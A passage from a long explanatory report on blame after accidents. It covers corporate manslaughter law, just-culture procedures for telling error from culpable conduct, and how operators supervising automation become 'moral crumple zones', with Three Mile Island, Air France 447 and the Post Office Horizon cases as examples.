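Some countries have changed their laws so that prosecutors no longer need to find one guilty director. The Corporate Manslaughter and Corporate Homicide Act 2007, which took effect across the United Kingdom in 2008, applies when the way an organization manages its activities causes a death and amounts to a gross breach of its duty of care. Jurors can consider the organization's attitudes and accepted practices as well as its written rules. Senior management's failings must still be a substantial part of the breach.

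That last condition helps large firms because their senior managers can show that they delegated safety to someone lower down. Prosecutors had won only about thirty convictions by the early 2020s, nearly all against small or medium-sized companies. The first company convicted was Cotswold Geotechnical Holdings, which had eight people. A court fined it £385,000 in 2011 after a trench collapsed on a young geologist. Prosecutors also charged a large hospital trust in Kent over a woman's death after childbirth, but the judge stopped the trial in 2016 for lack of evidence.

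Canada tried a different solution in 2004, after an explosion at the Westray coal mine killed 26 people. Its law lets prosecutors combine the conduct of several employees to prove a company's negligence, provided that a senior officer also fell far short of what was reasonable. Prosecutors have rarely used the law, and it achieved little at Lac-Mégantic, where the company had no money left to pay a large fine.

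Spanish courts can convict companies only of certain listed crimes, which do not include manslaughter. Greek criminal law punishes only individuals. Prosecutors in the Santiago and Tempi cases therefore had to find individuals to prosecute.

Ordinary safety offences have worked better against big companies, because they require no proof of a guilty mind or even of a death. After a broken rail killed four people at Hatfield in England in 2000, manslaughter charges against the maintenance company and several managers failed. The courts still fined that company and the track's owner more than £10 million for safety breaches. But bereaved families may object that such convictions treat a death as a lapse in paperwork.

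### Safety reports and statements as evidence

Prosecutors could prove more against operators if they could use everything operators tell safety investigators. In aviation, Annex 13 allows a state to release witness statements and cockpit recordings for a trial only if a designated authority decides that the benefit outweighs the likely harm to safety investigations. The High Court in London applied a similar test in 2016, after a display aircraft crashed at Shoreham and killed eleven people. It let the police have the cockpit film but not the pilot's interviews with safety investigators, and a jury later acquitted him.

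The protection has gaps. The American ban on using NTSB conclusions applies only to civil suits for damages, and lawyers may use the factual material. Police can also question the same witnesses. Outside transport, the safeguards are often weaker. Vaught's account to state investigators, for example, became part of the case against her.

These rules can also hurt the operator. Canadian law keeps the opinions of the Transportation Safety Board's investigators out of court, so Harding's lawyers had to use other witnesses to establish the failings of the railway that employed him. A defendant with little money may not manage that, and the jury would then hear much more about the operator than about the company.

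### Whether prosecution discourages reporting

Safety specialists often object that prosecuting mistakes frightens people into hiding them, and the American Nurses Association warned of this after Vaught's conviction. The concern is sensible, since Vaught reported her error and her employer concealed it, but only she went to trial.

The best-known figures on prosecution and incident reporting come from air traffic control. Dutch prosecutors charged three controllers over a 1998 near miss at Amsterdam's Schiphol airport in which nobody was hurt. Dekker, who opposes most such prosecutions, has written that controllers' incident reports fell by half the following year. In Denmark, a 2001 law gave people who reported incidents protection from punishment, and controllers reportedly went from filing about 15 reports to more than 900 in a year.

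This evidence is suggestive but weak. Neither comparison had a control group. The Danish law also made reporting compulsory and confidential, so the increase does not show how much fear of prosecution had mattered. The rise from 15 reports is too large to dismiss, but less fear of employers or of embarrassment in the press could explain some of it. Surveys that ask nurses whether a conviction would make them report less measure only intentions, and angry or frightened people may not act as they predict. It is fair to conclude that a well-publicized prosecution can reduce reporting for a time, but nobody has shown how large the effect usually is or how long it lasts.

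### The case for prosecution

Bereaved families often want more than a safety report can give them. Paul Njoroge lost his wife, three children and mother-in-law in the second MAX crash. Yamat, in *Families of plane crash victims ask US appeals court*, quotes him saying "there wouldn't be meaningful accountability without a trial". A trial can force witnesses to answer in public, while a settlement lets a company pay without having its decisions examined. But not all families agree, and Boeing's lawyer told the court that more than 60 supported the company's latest agreement.

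Prosecution may also deter recklessness, since a driver can decide not to take a phone call and a pilot can decide not to drink before a flight. The threat of prison is much less likely to prevent a slip such as picking up the wrong vial, because the person does not know they are making it. Deterrence is therefore a better argument for charging people who knowingly took risks, including managers who ignored warnings, than for charging Vaught.

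Equality before the law is a harder argument for prosecuting operators to answer. A motorist who killed someone while distracted by a phone could expect to be prosecuted, and it would be odd to exempt train drivers because their employers also made mistakes. But the same principle counts against charging a nurse while ignoring her hospital. Arizona prosecutors charged Rafaela Vasquez, the safety driver in a fatal automated-car crash, but not her employer, Uber.

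A prosecutor with good evidence against only the operator has no fair option. Charging the operator alone leaves others unpunished, but dropping the case means ignoring a real crime. Spain's government has faced a version of this problem since September 2026, when Garzón, the driver convicted over the Angrois derailment, applied for a pardon. Infobae's *La entrada a prisión del maquinista del Alvia que descarriló en Angrois* (2026) reports that the judge who convicted him supports the pardon, calling his lapse serious but very brief, as do most of the victims consulted. The local chief prosecutor favours a partial pardon. On 14 October the judge suspended the prison sentence until the cabinet decides, which it has a year to do. The main victims' association lamented that after 13 years nobody was responsible, according to Pérez Vilar's *El maquinista de Angrois recibe «con tranquilidad» la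 suspensión* (2026).

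## How just culture separates error from culpable conduct

Most operators who make a serious mistake are never prosecuted, but their employer may discipline them and a regulator may take away their licence. In aviation, railways and health care, many employers and regulators follow a policy called just culture, under which they do not punish staff for honest mistakes but may still punish reckless or malicious conduct. The main purpose is to learn about dangers from the people who see them first, who are unlikely to report a mistake if they could lose their job for it.

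### From confidential reports to a legal definition

Just culture developed from confidential reporting in aviation. In December 1974 a TWA jet approaching Washington descended too early and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. A United Airlines crew had narrowly escaped the same accident six weeks before, but United's warning to its own pilots never reached TWA's. The FAA then set up a reporting system for the whole industry and had NASA run it, so that pilots would not have to report their mistakes to the agency that could suspend their licences. The FAA also agreed to take no action against the licence of a pilot who reported breaking a rule, provided that the violation was "inadvertent and not deliberate" (David Marx, *Patient Safety and the "Just Culture"*, 2001). Britain's Civil Aviation Authority went further, telling airlines that it expected them not to punish staff for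 lapses they had reported, except in flagrant cases such as gross negligence.

Calls for a "no-blame" culture had become fashionable by the 1990s. In *Achieving a safe culture*, Reason (1998) thought a complete amnesty would be a mistake because workers usually know which colleagues habitually break the rules and lose faith in managers who tolerate it. According to *A Roadmap to a Just Culture* (2004), a guide from the international aviation safety network GAIN, Reason's 1997 book describes a just culture as an atmosphere of trust in which staff readily provide safety information but also know where acceptable behaviour ends.

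Marx brought the idea to American hospitals, where discipline often depended on what happened to the patient. He describes a hospital in Texas that gave nurses points for each medication error. The outcome added 5 points if the error did no harm and 70 if it was fatal, and the type of mistake and the drug added a few more. A nurse with more than 55 points could lose their job, so one fatal slip was enough. An intoxicated nurse who happened to harm nobody might score between 10 and 20.

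European law adopted similar protections. *Article 16 Protection of the source of information* (2008), part of an EU aviation regulation, barred governments from bringing proceedings over unintentional violations that they knew of only because someone had reported them, except in cases of gross negligence. Regulation 376/2014, which has applied since November 2015, defines just culture as one in which frontline operators and others are not punished for actions, omissions or decisions that match their experience and training, but in which gross negligence, wilful violations and destructive acts are not tolerated.

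The 2014 regulation also bars employers from using an incident report against the person who wrote it or anyone mentioned in it, except in cases of wilful misconduct or very serious disregard of an obvious risk. Each organization must consult staff representatives and adopt internal rules for applying these principles. National criminal law still applies, so a prosecutor may charge a controller even if the employer decides the controller made an honest mistake.

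### Reason's decision tree

Terms such as "gross negligence" do not tell a manager what to do about a particular employee. Reason therefore drew a decision tree, which GAIN reproduces from his 1997 book. The manager goes through it separately for each unsafe act that contributed to an accident:

1. Did the person intend the action? If so, did they also intend the harm? Someone who intended both may have committed sabotage or another crime.
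2. Had the person taken an unauthorized substance? A medical reason for taking it reduces the blame but does not remove it.
3. Did the person knowingly violate a safe operating procedure? If so, was the procedure available, workable, intelligible and correct? If it was, the act is a possible reckless violation. If it was not, the act is a "system-induced" violation, for which the person is less to blame.
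4. Would a comparable colleague have done the same? If not, did poor training, poor selection or inexperience explain the difference? If one of them did, the act is a system-induced error. Otherwise it may be negligent.
5. Does the person have a history of unsafe acts? The error is blameless either way, but someone with such a history may need training or counselling.

The fourth question is the substitution test, which Reason took from Neil Johnston, a training captain at the airline Aer Lingus. The manager asks whether someone with similar qualifications and experience, in the operator's place, would probably have behaved differently, given how events looked at the time. If not, there is no point in blaming the operator.

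Reason also suggests asking the operator's colleagues whether they could be sure they would not have made the same mistake. This version is easier for the operator to pass. A fellow controller who would notice a van on the runway nine times out of ten would probably have behaved differently, but could not be sure. The choice between the two wordings can therefore decide whether an operator faces discipline.

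The third question matters because some violations are more excusable than others. Reason gives the example of a technician who misses a crack in an aircraft after inspecting it from the ground with a torch. If he did this to save himself the trouble of fetching a work stand and bright lights, he deserves blame. If the stand was broken, no lights were available and the aircraft was about to leave, Reason holds the company responsible. In his foreword to GAIN's guide, he estimates that organizations using such methods judge only about 10 per cent of the actions behind bad events to be culpable, but he gives no data.

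### Marx's three classes

Marx's 2001 paper uses four overlapping categories: human error, negligence, recklessness and knowing violations. By the time of PSNet's *In Conversation with...David Marx, JD* (2007), an interview for an American patient safety website, he had reduced them to three classes of conduct:

| Class | Meaning | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Human error | An inadvertent act, such as driving faster than one meant to | Console the person |
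| At-risk behaviour | A shortcut that increases the danger, which the person thinks is safe or justified | Coach the person |
| Reckless behaviour | A conscious choice to put others in harm's way, such as driving drunk | Punish the person |

The response should be the same whether or not anyone comes to harm. Managers should also look for faults in the working conditions. A decision chart from UMMS (2020), a hospital group in Maryland, includes a reminder to check for "system failure" after each of its three results.

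Marx doubts that punishment can deter negligence because a negligent person, like someone who makes a slip, is unaware of the risk. The American Law Institute, a body of legal scholars and practitioners, has argued that the threat of punishment may still make people pay more attention before they act. Marx accepts that this is possible, but thinks an employer gains more by hearing about mistakes than by frightening people into avoiding them. He cites aviation and industrial safety programmes that cut accidents after they encouraged reporting. Those programmes also changed other things, so his argument is reasonable but not proven.

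At-risk behaviour is the most useful of the three classes, because it covers violations that almost everyone commits. One US airline found that more than half of its maintenance mishaps involved a knowing violation of company policy, and most of these violations had become normal practice. An employer that punished all violations would probably learn less about them, because employees would claim to have followed the procedure.

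### One controller, two procedures

Suppose an airport requires its tower controllers to phone a colleague before every take-off to confirm that no vehicle is on the runway. The call takes 20 seconds, and for years controllers have skipped it at busy times. Their manager knows this but has never objected, because the airport wants as many departures as possible. One evening a controller skips the call and clears a jet for take-off while an inspection van is on the runway. The pilot sees the van and stops in time.

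The controller meant to skip the call but not to endanger anyone, and she had not taken any drugs. She knowingly violated a procedure, so the result under Reason's tree depends on whether the procedure was workable. The manager may insist that it was, because the controller could have held the jet for 20 seconds, which would make her act a possible reckless violation. Her colleagues may reply that nobody could make every call and keep to the schedule, which would make it a system-induced violation.

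She would easily pass the substitution test, since her colleagues skip the call too, but the tree does not apply that test to knowing violations. GAIN's written summary of the tree is more lenient than the diagram because it adds the question of whether the violation had become automatic or part of local working practice.

Under Marx's scheme, the result depends mostly on what the controller believed about the risk. If years of uneventful take-offs had convinced her that the call was unnecessary, her conduct was at-risk behaviour, which calls for coaching. Marx analyses a similar case. A hospital worker labelled blood samples away from the bedside so that she could turn off the lights for an annoyed patient. She mislabelled a tube, and the patient had a bad reaction to the wrong blood. Marx concludes that she was not reckless, because she saw no serious danger in labelling the tubes elsewhere.

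| What the decision maker accepts | Reason's tree | Marx's classes |
|---|---|---|
| She forgot the call, as a colleague might have | Blameless error | Human error |
| She had time to call but thought it unnecessary | Possible reckless violation | At-risk behaviour |
| The schedule left no time for the call | System-induced violation | At-risk behaviour, or a justified choice |
| She knew a van might be on the runway and took the chance | Possible reckless violation | Reckless behaviour |

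Under both procedures, she does not deserve punishment for forgetting, but she may deserve it for knowingly putting lives at risk. They differ most when she had time to call but sincerely thought it unnecessary. Marx's answer is fairer here, because everyone around her, including her manager, had behaved as if the call did not matter. But it depends on a judgement about her state of mind, and she has an obvious reason to say she thought skipping the call was safe. A *Just Culture Guide* (2017) from Los Angeles County turns this judgement into an explicit question about whether the employee had a "good faith, but mistaken" belief that the risk was insignificant or justifiable.

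### Who draws the line

Dekker objects that both procedures treat culpability as a property of the act, when it partly depends on who describes the act and in what terms. He therefore thinks who draws the line between error and culpable conduct matters more than where it falls. *Just Culture Guidance Material* (2022), a guide for European air traffic management, accepts much of this criticism. It says that this line defines a just culture but also makes it hard to put into practice.

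An experiment in Spain suggests that whether unsafe conduct is classed as error or recklessness depends a lot on who is judging it. Lorenzo, Gil-Hernández and colleagues (2026), in *Classifying Unsafe Health and Care Behaviors in the Context of Just Culture*, showed short animated videos of unsafe care to 449 people. Most were health professionals, and the rest included journalists and representatives of patients' associations. They classified each person's conduct as honest error, at-risk behaviour or reckless behaviour. Their answers matched the researchers' classification 48.4 per cent of the time, compared with about a third expected from guessing. Agreement was 67.4 per cent for conduct the researchers considered reckless and 46 per cent for at-risk behaviour.

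Because the researchers chose borderline conduct, people would probably agree more often about ordinary cases. Their classification was not an independent standard, so participants who disagreed with it were not necessarily wrong. But managers most need a procedure for borderline cases, and this procedure did not lead people to the same answer.

People with power may also use the procedure to their advantage. Marx told PSNet that hospital staff had very different ideas of how to hold a doctor and a nurse accountable for the same failure to wash their hands. Another PSNet interview describes research by Terry von Thaden in American hospitals, in which doctors typically found the results of just-culture procedures fair and nurses typically found them unfair. This does not show which group was right, but just-culture policies depend on trust, so distrust among the people they most often judge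 is a problem.

Outcome bias can also affect the classification, even though both procedures require managers to ignore the outcome. The controller's manager may call her shortcut at-risk after a near miss and reckless after a collision. Lorenzo and colleagues left fatal outcomes out of their videos to limit this effect, so their results do not show how people would classify the same conduct after a death.

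The most serious objection concerning scapegoating is that the manager in the tower case may be the one who applies the procedure. He knew about the skipped calls and could have stopped them, but the basic versions of the tree and the three classes include no question about him. He also helped determine how others would judge the controller. Marx accepts that local culture decides which conduct counts as reckless, so a manager can make a shortcut look more excusable by tolerating it for years, or reckless by suddenly condemning it. Even an accurate verdict on the controller doesn't show whether she took more than her share of the blame, because it doesn't compare her conduct with the manager's.

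Some organizations have tried to correct this. *A Guide to using the Fair Culture Flowchart* (2013), written for Network Rail, which runs most of Britain's railway track, recommends actions for both the individual and their manager. GAIN also reproduces a chart in which the psychologist Patrick Hudson recommends coaching people at every level for condoning a routine violation. Reason's tree can apply to managers too, since their decisions may be unsafe acts, but whether anyone applies it to them depends on who runs the inquiry. Reason recommends that colleagues judge the case along with managers. This would help the controller, but colleagues may be reluctant to accuse their own boss.

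Workers who have gone through such a process may still see it as punishment. Heraghty, Rae and Dekker (2020), in *Managing accidents using retributive justice mechanisms*, studied how people involved in five workplace accidents felt they were treated. The employers had used retributive methods, which focus on who broke a rule and what that person deserves. The researchers concluded that these methods harmed the workers' mental health and the organization's performance and ability to learn. With five cases and no comparison group, the study cannot separate the effects of the inquiry from those of the accident, but it does show that a policy meant to protect workers can leave them feeling mistreated.

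### Restorative just culture

Dekker's alternative is restorative just culture, which aims to repair the harm an accident has caused and the relationships it has damaged. According to *Retributive and Restorative Just Cultures*, a chapter from his book on the subject, the main questions in this approach are who has been hurt, what they need, and who is obliged to meet those needs. In *A new Just Culture algorithm*, Dekker advises asking what was responsible for an accident rather than who was responsible.

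In the tower case, the van driver may need an explanation and assurance that it will not happen again. The controller may need support before she returns to work. The manager is obliged to make time for the telephone call or replace it with something more reliable, such as a runway sensor. Under the restorative approach, this obligation can be identified without first proving that the manager was at fault, which makes it harder for him to treat the controller's mistake as the end of the matter.

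The approach also gives injured people and their families a larger part in the response. *Humanizing harm* argues that a meeting between them and the staff responsible can produce a more meaningful apology. It cites evidence, which it calls tentative, that most people find telling their story validating. New Zealand has made such meetings part of national policy, according to *Restorative initiatives*, and since 2023 has expected health services to offer a restorative response after harm.

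Restorative methods do not remove the need to judge conduct. An air traffic controller who repeatedly and recklessly risks lives has to stop directing traffic, even if she apologizes sincerely and everyone understands why she did it. Some families will also want punishment, and an employer could use a restorative meeting to keep damaging facts out of court. Dekker does not oppose accountability, but whoever runs the meeting still has considerable power over who has to account for what.

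### Mersey Care

The best-known trial of restorative just culture began in 2016 at Mersey Care, a National Health Service (NHS) trust in north-west England that provides mental health and community care. *The last resort*, a paper on staff discipline at a Welsh health board, summarizes the reported results as fewer suspensions and dismissals, more reports of adverse events, less staff absence and better retention. For sickness absence, however, the original evaluation found only that it was rising more slowly than before.

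The evaluators interviewed staff and compared the trust's records of costs, suspensions and absence before and after the change. They estimated a total economic benefit of about £2.5 million, roughly 1 per cent of the trust's costs or 2 per cent of its labour costs. They had no comparison trust, and they adjusted the figures for growth because Mersey Care was taking over other health services at the time. The evaluators included the trust's chief executive, its head of workforce and Dekker, so they had an interest in the result.

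The fall in suspensions is fairly good evidence that the trust punished fewer people, since managers decide whom to suspend and the policy required them to do so less often. It does not show that they made fairer decisions about the people they still suspended. The increase in reports probably means staff felt safer speaking up, though a rise in incidents would also have increased reports. The results do not show that fewer patients came to harm.

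Other organizations may not be able to repeat Mersey Care's results. Some that have adopted restorative just culture have seen no significant or lasting success. Mersey Care had the strong support of its chief executive, which may have mattered as much as the method.

### Whether just culture reduces blame or harm

Fear of punishment has remained common in health care long after Reason and Marx published their procedures. In 2018 the US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality published survey results from 630 hospitals. On average, 47 per cent of staff gave favourable answers to the questions about punishment, such as whether their mistakes were held against them. This was the lowest score among the survey's twelve topics. In recent annual surveys of the NHS in England, about 60 per cent of staff have agreed that their employer treats people involved in errors fairly, though many of the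 others had no opinion. These surveys measure what staff expect, which may differ from what would happen to them.

Recent research suggests that staff may still feel blamed after an employer adopts investigations that focus on the system (*Understanding adverse incident responses in mental health care*). *Decades of failure to prevent harm to patients*, a study of health staff in Australia and other countries, found that a culture of blame persists in some places.

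Most evaluations do not measure injuries. *From blame to learning*, published in January 2026, assessed a just-culture programme for head nurses by its effect on whether their nurses kept silent or reported errors. *Effects of Just Culture and Empowerment on Patient Safety Activities* linked just culture to nurses' safety activities, such as the precautions they take, but not to the number of patients harmed. *Decades of failure to prevent harm to patients* cites research that associates restorative just culture with lower death rates. But hospitals with considerate managers may also have more staff and better equipment, so the association does not show that the policy saved lives.

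Just culture can reduce formal punishment when senior managers want it to, as the Mersey Care figures suggest, and it probably encourages reporting. Nobody has convincingly shown that it makes blame fairer or reduces harm. Even *Adverse event reporting and patient safety*, which strongly recommends just culture, calls for standard measures to evaluate it. A convincing trial would introduce the policy at some randomly chosen hospitals before others. Outside reviewers would count injuries and compare how each hospital treated the managers and the staff involved in the same incidents.

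## Why the person supervising automation attracts blame

Just-culture procedures often include a test of whether a comparable colleague would have done the same as the operator. This test is harder to apply when the operator's job is to watch a machine and step in if it fails. The operator may do very little for most of a shift, and engineers decided long ago how the machine would behave. The employer and the law usually still hold the operator responsible for the result.

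In *Moral Crumple Zones*, the anthropologist Elish (2019) uses the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who absorbs the blame when an automated system fails, although they had limited control over it. The term comes from the part of a car that folds up in a crash to protect the people inside. Elish argues that control has moved to the machine and its designers while responsibility has stayed with the human operator. US aviation rules, for example, make the pilot in command directly responsible for operating the aircraft, even if a computer flies it for most of the journey.

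Elish distinguishes a moral crumple zone from an ordinary scapegoat, because the blame protects the reputation of the technology. Nobody has to intend this.

Elish's evidence is two accidents, the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island and the crash of Air France 447, and some of the news coverage of each. Several prominent stories put the operators first and the design of the equipment much lower down. She did not count a representative sample of stories or compare them with coverage of accidents that involved no automation, so she cannot show how common the pattern is or that automation causes it. Her claim that self-driving cars would "probably" create moral crumple zones was also a prediction.

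Elish describes an exception. In the 1980s, a radiation therapy machine called the Therac-25 gave massive overdoses in six known accidents, and the blame went to the manufacturer rather than the technicians. Elish suggests this was because the accidents became public slowly, after months of inquiries, and because the technicians had almost no way of knowing that anything was wrong. An operator who can see that something is wrong but not what it is may therefore be more likely to be blamed.

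### From routine work to an emergency

In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge explained why people who supervise machines often fail at critical moments. A designer who considers people unreliable automates as much as possible and leaves the operator the tasks that the designer could not work out how to automate. The operator also has to monitor the machine and take over if it goes wrong. Ironically, a more advanced system may depend even more on its operator, who has less practice and faces only the unusual problems.

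Monitoring is difficult because attention fades. In 1948 the psychologist Norman Mackworth published an experiment in which people watched a pointer move around a blank dial for two hours and reported its occasional double jumps. They missed about 16 per cent of these in the first half-hour and more than a quarter in each half-hour after that. Their task resembles waiting for a reliable machine to fail, but a real control room is less monotonous, so the figures may not apply there.

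Skills also fade, some more than others. In 2014 Stephen Casner and colleagues tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator with much of the automation switched off. Their skill at scanning the instruments and handling the controls was a little rusty but mostly intact. They had more trouble with mental tasks, such as keeping track of their position without a map display and recognizing that an instrument had failed. Pilots are likely to need these mental skills first in an emergency.

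A person supervising automation also needs time to take over. In a simulator study by Alexander Eriksson and Neville Stanton (2017), 26 drivers took between 1.9 and 25.7 seconds to resume control of an automated car when there was no emergency. People react faster when a situation is urgent, but they may react less well. Christian Gold and colleagues (2013) found that drivers given five seconds' warning of an obstacle responded sooner than drivers given seven, but checked their mirrors less and braked more. Zhang and colleagues (2019) pooled 129 studies and found that drivers took longer when they had a handheld device and less time if they had already practised a takeover in the experiment.

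These studies support the first part of the process fairly well, but they did not measure blame. Elish explains how the failure becomes "human error" by pointing to certification, under which an autopilot counts as working correctly if it gives the pilot the specified time to take control. If the pilot then crashes, the pilot is the only part of the system that has officially malfunctioned. This explanation somewhat exaggerates the gap in the rules, because since 2013 US standards for new airliner designs have required cockpit equipment that helps crews avoid and manage errors. But most airliners in service when Elish wrote had older designs.

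### Three Mile Island

Early on 28 March 1979, maintenance workers at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania accidentally cut off the water that carried heat away from one of its reactors. The reactor shut down automatically. A relief valve opened to release pressure, as designed, but then jammed open and let cooling water escape. The valve's light on the control panel showed only that the system had sent the signal to close.

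The operators had no gauge for the water level in the reactor core and had to infer it from another tank, which stayed full. They concluded there was too much water and cut back the emergency cooling, which had started automatically, and more than a third of the core melted.

Two weeks later the Los Angeles Times reported on its front page that human error was primarily to blame. An Associated Press story on the regulator's findings also led with the operators and left the poor design of control rooms until the end.

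The President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island, which reported that October, went further than these stories. It agreed that the accident would have been fairly insignificant if the operators had left the emergency cooling on, but thought that this "does not speak to the fundamental causes of the accident". It criticized the operators' training, their unclear procedures and the control room, and held the plant's owner, its suppliers and the regulator responsible for these problems. Operators at a similar plant in Ohio had made the same mistake with a stuck valve in 1977. Engineers at the company that built both reactors had called for clearer instructions, but these never reached Three Mile Island.

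Elish thinks the commission still stressed human failure too much, and quotes its statement that the equipment was good enough that, "except for human failures", the accident would have been minor. But the commission applied that phrase to managers and regulators as well as operators. Three Mile Island is good evidence that early press coverage was harsher on the operators than the facts justified, but much weaker evidence that the official inquiry was too harsh on them.

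### Air France 447

On 1 June 2009, an Air France Airbus A330 flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris crashed into the Atlantic, killing all 228 people on board. Ice crystals had blocked its pitot probes, which measure airspeed. Without reliable airspeed readings, the autopilot disconnected, and the flight computers switched to a mode that no longer kept the plane from stalling, which happens when the wings meet the air at too steep an angle and lose lift.

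One of the two co-pilots at the controls pulled the nose up, and the aircraft stalled. The remedy was to push the nose down, but he mostly kept pulling back while a synthetic voice repeated "stall". The captain returned from his rest too late to help. The angle became so extreme that the computer treated the readings as invalid and the warning stopped. Whenever a pilot lowered the nose, the readings became valid and the warning started again, so the correct action seemed to make things worse. The aircraft hit the sea less than four and a half minutes after the probes iced over.

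The *Final Report* (2012) of the BEA, the French air accident investigation agency, begins its sequence of causes with the blocked probes. It then lists the crew's errors: destabilizing the aircraft, not connecting the loss of speed readings with the right procedure, and never recognizing the stall. The agency attributed these errors partly to the crew's training and the information the cockpit gave them. CNN's headline mentioned only that the pilots had failed to react swiftly. Further down, the story reported that Airbus had known of icing problems with the probes and that airlines had begun to replace them, but not yet on this aircraft.

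No French court convicted anyone over the 2009 Rio-Paris crash until 2026. Investigating judges dismissed the case against Airbus and Air France in 2019, but another court sent the companies to trial. The trial judges acquitted them in 2023, finding some imprudence but no indisputable causal link with the crash, according to Claims Journal's *Airbus, Air France Found Guilty in 2009 Rio-Paris Crash* (2026). On 21 May 2026, the Paris appeal court convicted both companies of involuntary manslaughter and fined each the maximum of €225,000 (Cour d'appel de Paris, 2026).

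The court's summary, *Les fautes retenues* (2026), lists these faults:

| Company | What the court found |
|---|---|
| Airbus | The cockpit display did not explain the failure in its first seconds |
| Airbus | It had not introduced its stall recovery procedure before the accident |
| Airbus | It rated the probe failure "major" instead of "hazardous", so regulators did not ground the aircraft or require better training |
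| Airbus | It was slow to warn airlines of the danger |
| Air France | It had not trained its pilots adequately for this situation |
| Air France | It did not make proper use of reports from its own crews, who had met the same problem in 2008 and 2009 |

The judges rejected the companies' argument that only the pilots' mistakes had caused the crash. According to The Standard's *Air France, Airbus convicted of manslaughter in 2009 Paris-Rio crash*, the court called the companies "solely and entirely responsible". If that means the pilots' actions did not matter, it is hard to reconcile with the BEA's findings. The court worded its list of faults more carefully, describing each one as an indirect but certain contribution to the situation that made the deaths possible. French courts can convict a company of manslaughter for ordinary negligence that contributed indirectly to a death, but they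 can convict an individual who contributed only indirectly if the fault was more serious.

The convictions may not be final. In *AF447 Flight* (2026), Airbus announced an appeal to France's highest court and pointed out that prosecutors had asked for an acquittal at the first trial. Even so, the case shows that blame does not always stay with the crew. But the families needed almost 17 years to establish the companies' guilt, and far more people read about the pilots in 2012 than will read the judgment, which is more than 400 pages long.

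### Post Office Horizon

The largest known case of people taking the blame for a computer's errors arose from an accounting system rather than a crash or emergency. In 1999 the British Post Office began introducing Horizon, built by Fujitsu, in its branches. Self-employed subpostmasters ran most of them. When faults in Horizon made it look as though money was missing, the Post Office demanded that subpostmasters repay it and prosecuted many of them for theft or false accounting.

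Jo Hamilton, who ran a village branch in Hampshire, called the Post Office's helpline about a shortfall of roughly £2,000. She followed the instructions, and the shortfall doubled. She later pleaded guilty to false accounting to avoid a theft charge, and the Court of Appeal quashed her conviction in 2021.

The number of people affected depends on which prosecutions are counted. A BBC summary reports that more than 900 people were wrongly accused, while The Independent's *Post Office Horizon scandal may have caused at least 13 suicides* reports that about 1,000 were wrongly convicted between 1999 and 2015. The Post Office brought most of the cases itself, so the organization that claimed to have lost the money also investigated the suspects and decided whether to charge them. Computer Weekly's *‘It beggars belief’ as DWP ‘drags its heels’ over subpostmaster prosecutions reviews* (2026) reports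 that the government's benefits department prosecuted about 100 more subpostmasters with the Post Office's support.

A legal presumption made these cases harder to defend. Until 2000, prosecutors in England and Wales had to show that a computer was working properly before they could use its records. Parliament repealed that rule on the advice of the Law Commission. Courts have since presumed that a computer was working unless there is evidence to the contrary, as a UK government press release explains. A subpostmaster therefore had to produce evidence of a fault, but the Post Office and Fujitsu held the records that might have shown one.

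The old rule might not have saved the subpostmasters, however. Courts had accepted assurances from people who used a computer but had no technical expertise, and the Post Office would readily have given such an assurance about Horizon. The larger failure was that the Post Office did not disclose what it knew. In January 2025 the government published *Use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings*, a call for evidence on changing the presumption. In September 2026 its website still listed the call only as closed.

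Several people knew enough to doubt the prosecutions. Fujitsu's engineers had recorded bugs that affected branch accounts, and some could alter those accounts remotely, which the Post Office denied for years. In July 2013 a barrister advising the Post Office warned that a Fujitsu engineer had given evidence for the prosecution without mentioning bugs he knew about. The Post Office stopped most of its prosecutions but did not disclose the warning to people who had already been convicted. In 2019 a High Court judge found that the earlier version of Horizon had been far from reliable.

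Sir Wyn Williams, who chairs the public inquiry, published the first volume of his final report in July 2025. He concluded that Post Office employees, some of them senior, knew or should have known that Horizon could make errors, while the organization maintained that its data was accurate. He found a real possibility that 13 people had killed themselves because of what happened to them. At least 59 others had contemplated suicide. Parliament had already quashed hundreds of the convictions by law in May 2024.

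By 30 September 2026 the government had paid about £1,731 million to more than 14,000 claimants and settled 87 per cent of the claims it had received, according to the Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade's *New action on redress for postmasters affected by Post Office scandals*. Most claimants had no conviction but had lost money or their livelihoods. Individual managers have faced much lighter consequences. Post Office Scandal's *Post Office Inquiry final report delayed yet again* reported in mid-2026 that the police were waiting for the rest of the inquiry's report before recommending any charges.

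The Horizon case fits only part of Elish's theory. The subpostmasters used a computer rather than supervising one, and they did not lose concentration or fail to take over from it. But the Post Office protected the reputation of its technology at their expense, as she describes, and did so for much longer than early headlines could.

### When the supervisor really was negligent

The term "moral crumple zone" can also excuse people who deserve blame. Almost anyone who works with automation has limited control over it, so a supervisor who ignored an alarm could claim to be a crumple zone. Elish accepts that the operators at Three Mile Island made the accident worse, and that the Air France pilots should have had enough knowledge and time to recover. But she offers no method for deciding how much blame such mistakes deserve.

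Comparing blame with control, knowledge and authority gives different answers in the three cases:

| | Control | Knowledge | Authority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three Mile Island operators | Could have left the emergency cooling on | Misleading instruments and no word of the 1977 incident | None over the control room's design |
| Air France 447 pilots | Could have lowered the nose early on | A clear stall warning at first, but poor training and then contradictory signals | None over the probes or their own training |
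| Subpostmasters | None over Horizon's errors | No means of finding the faults | None over the software |

The pilots deserve some criticism, because raising the nose was a basic mistake and the aircraft was still recoverable for a while afterward. But a headline that blamed only them was unfair. The operators at Three Mile Island have a better excuse, since their decision made sense given what their instruments showed. The subpostmasters wrongly accused on the basis of Horizon data deserved no blame. Catino would not call them organizational scapegoats, because his definition requires some fault, but they were blamed for other people's failures.

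The research on attention helps with harder cases, such as that of the safety driver in Uber's fatal crash in Tempe, Arizona. If a supervisor's mind wanders after an hour of watching a reliable machine, most people in the same job would probably do no better. A supervisor who chooses to pick up a phone, knowing the danger, deserves blame, even though boredom makes the phone more tempting. But an employer also makes a choice when it gives one person a long, monotonous watch without breaks or a second person to help. The employer has more time than the supervisor to think about the danger, and the authority to reduce it.

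## Safety drivers and drivers blamed in automated-vehicle crashes

A safety driver is employed to watch an automated vehicle under test and take over when it errs. Rafaela Vasquez was doing this job for Uber in Tempe, Arizona, on the night of 18 March 2018. The car hit and killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across a wide road away from any crosswalk.

### The last six seconds in Tempe

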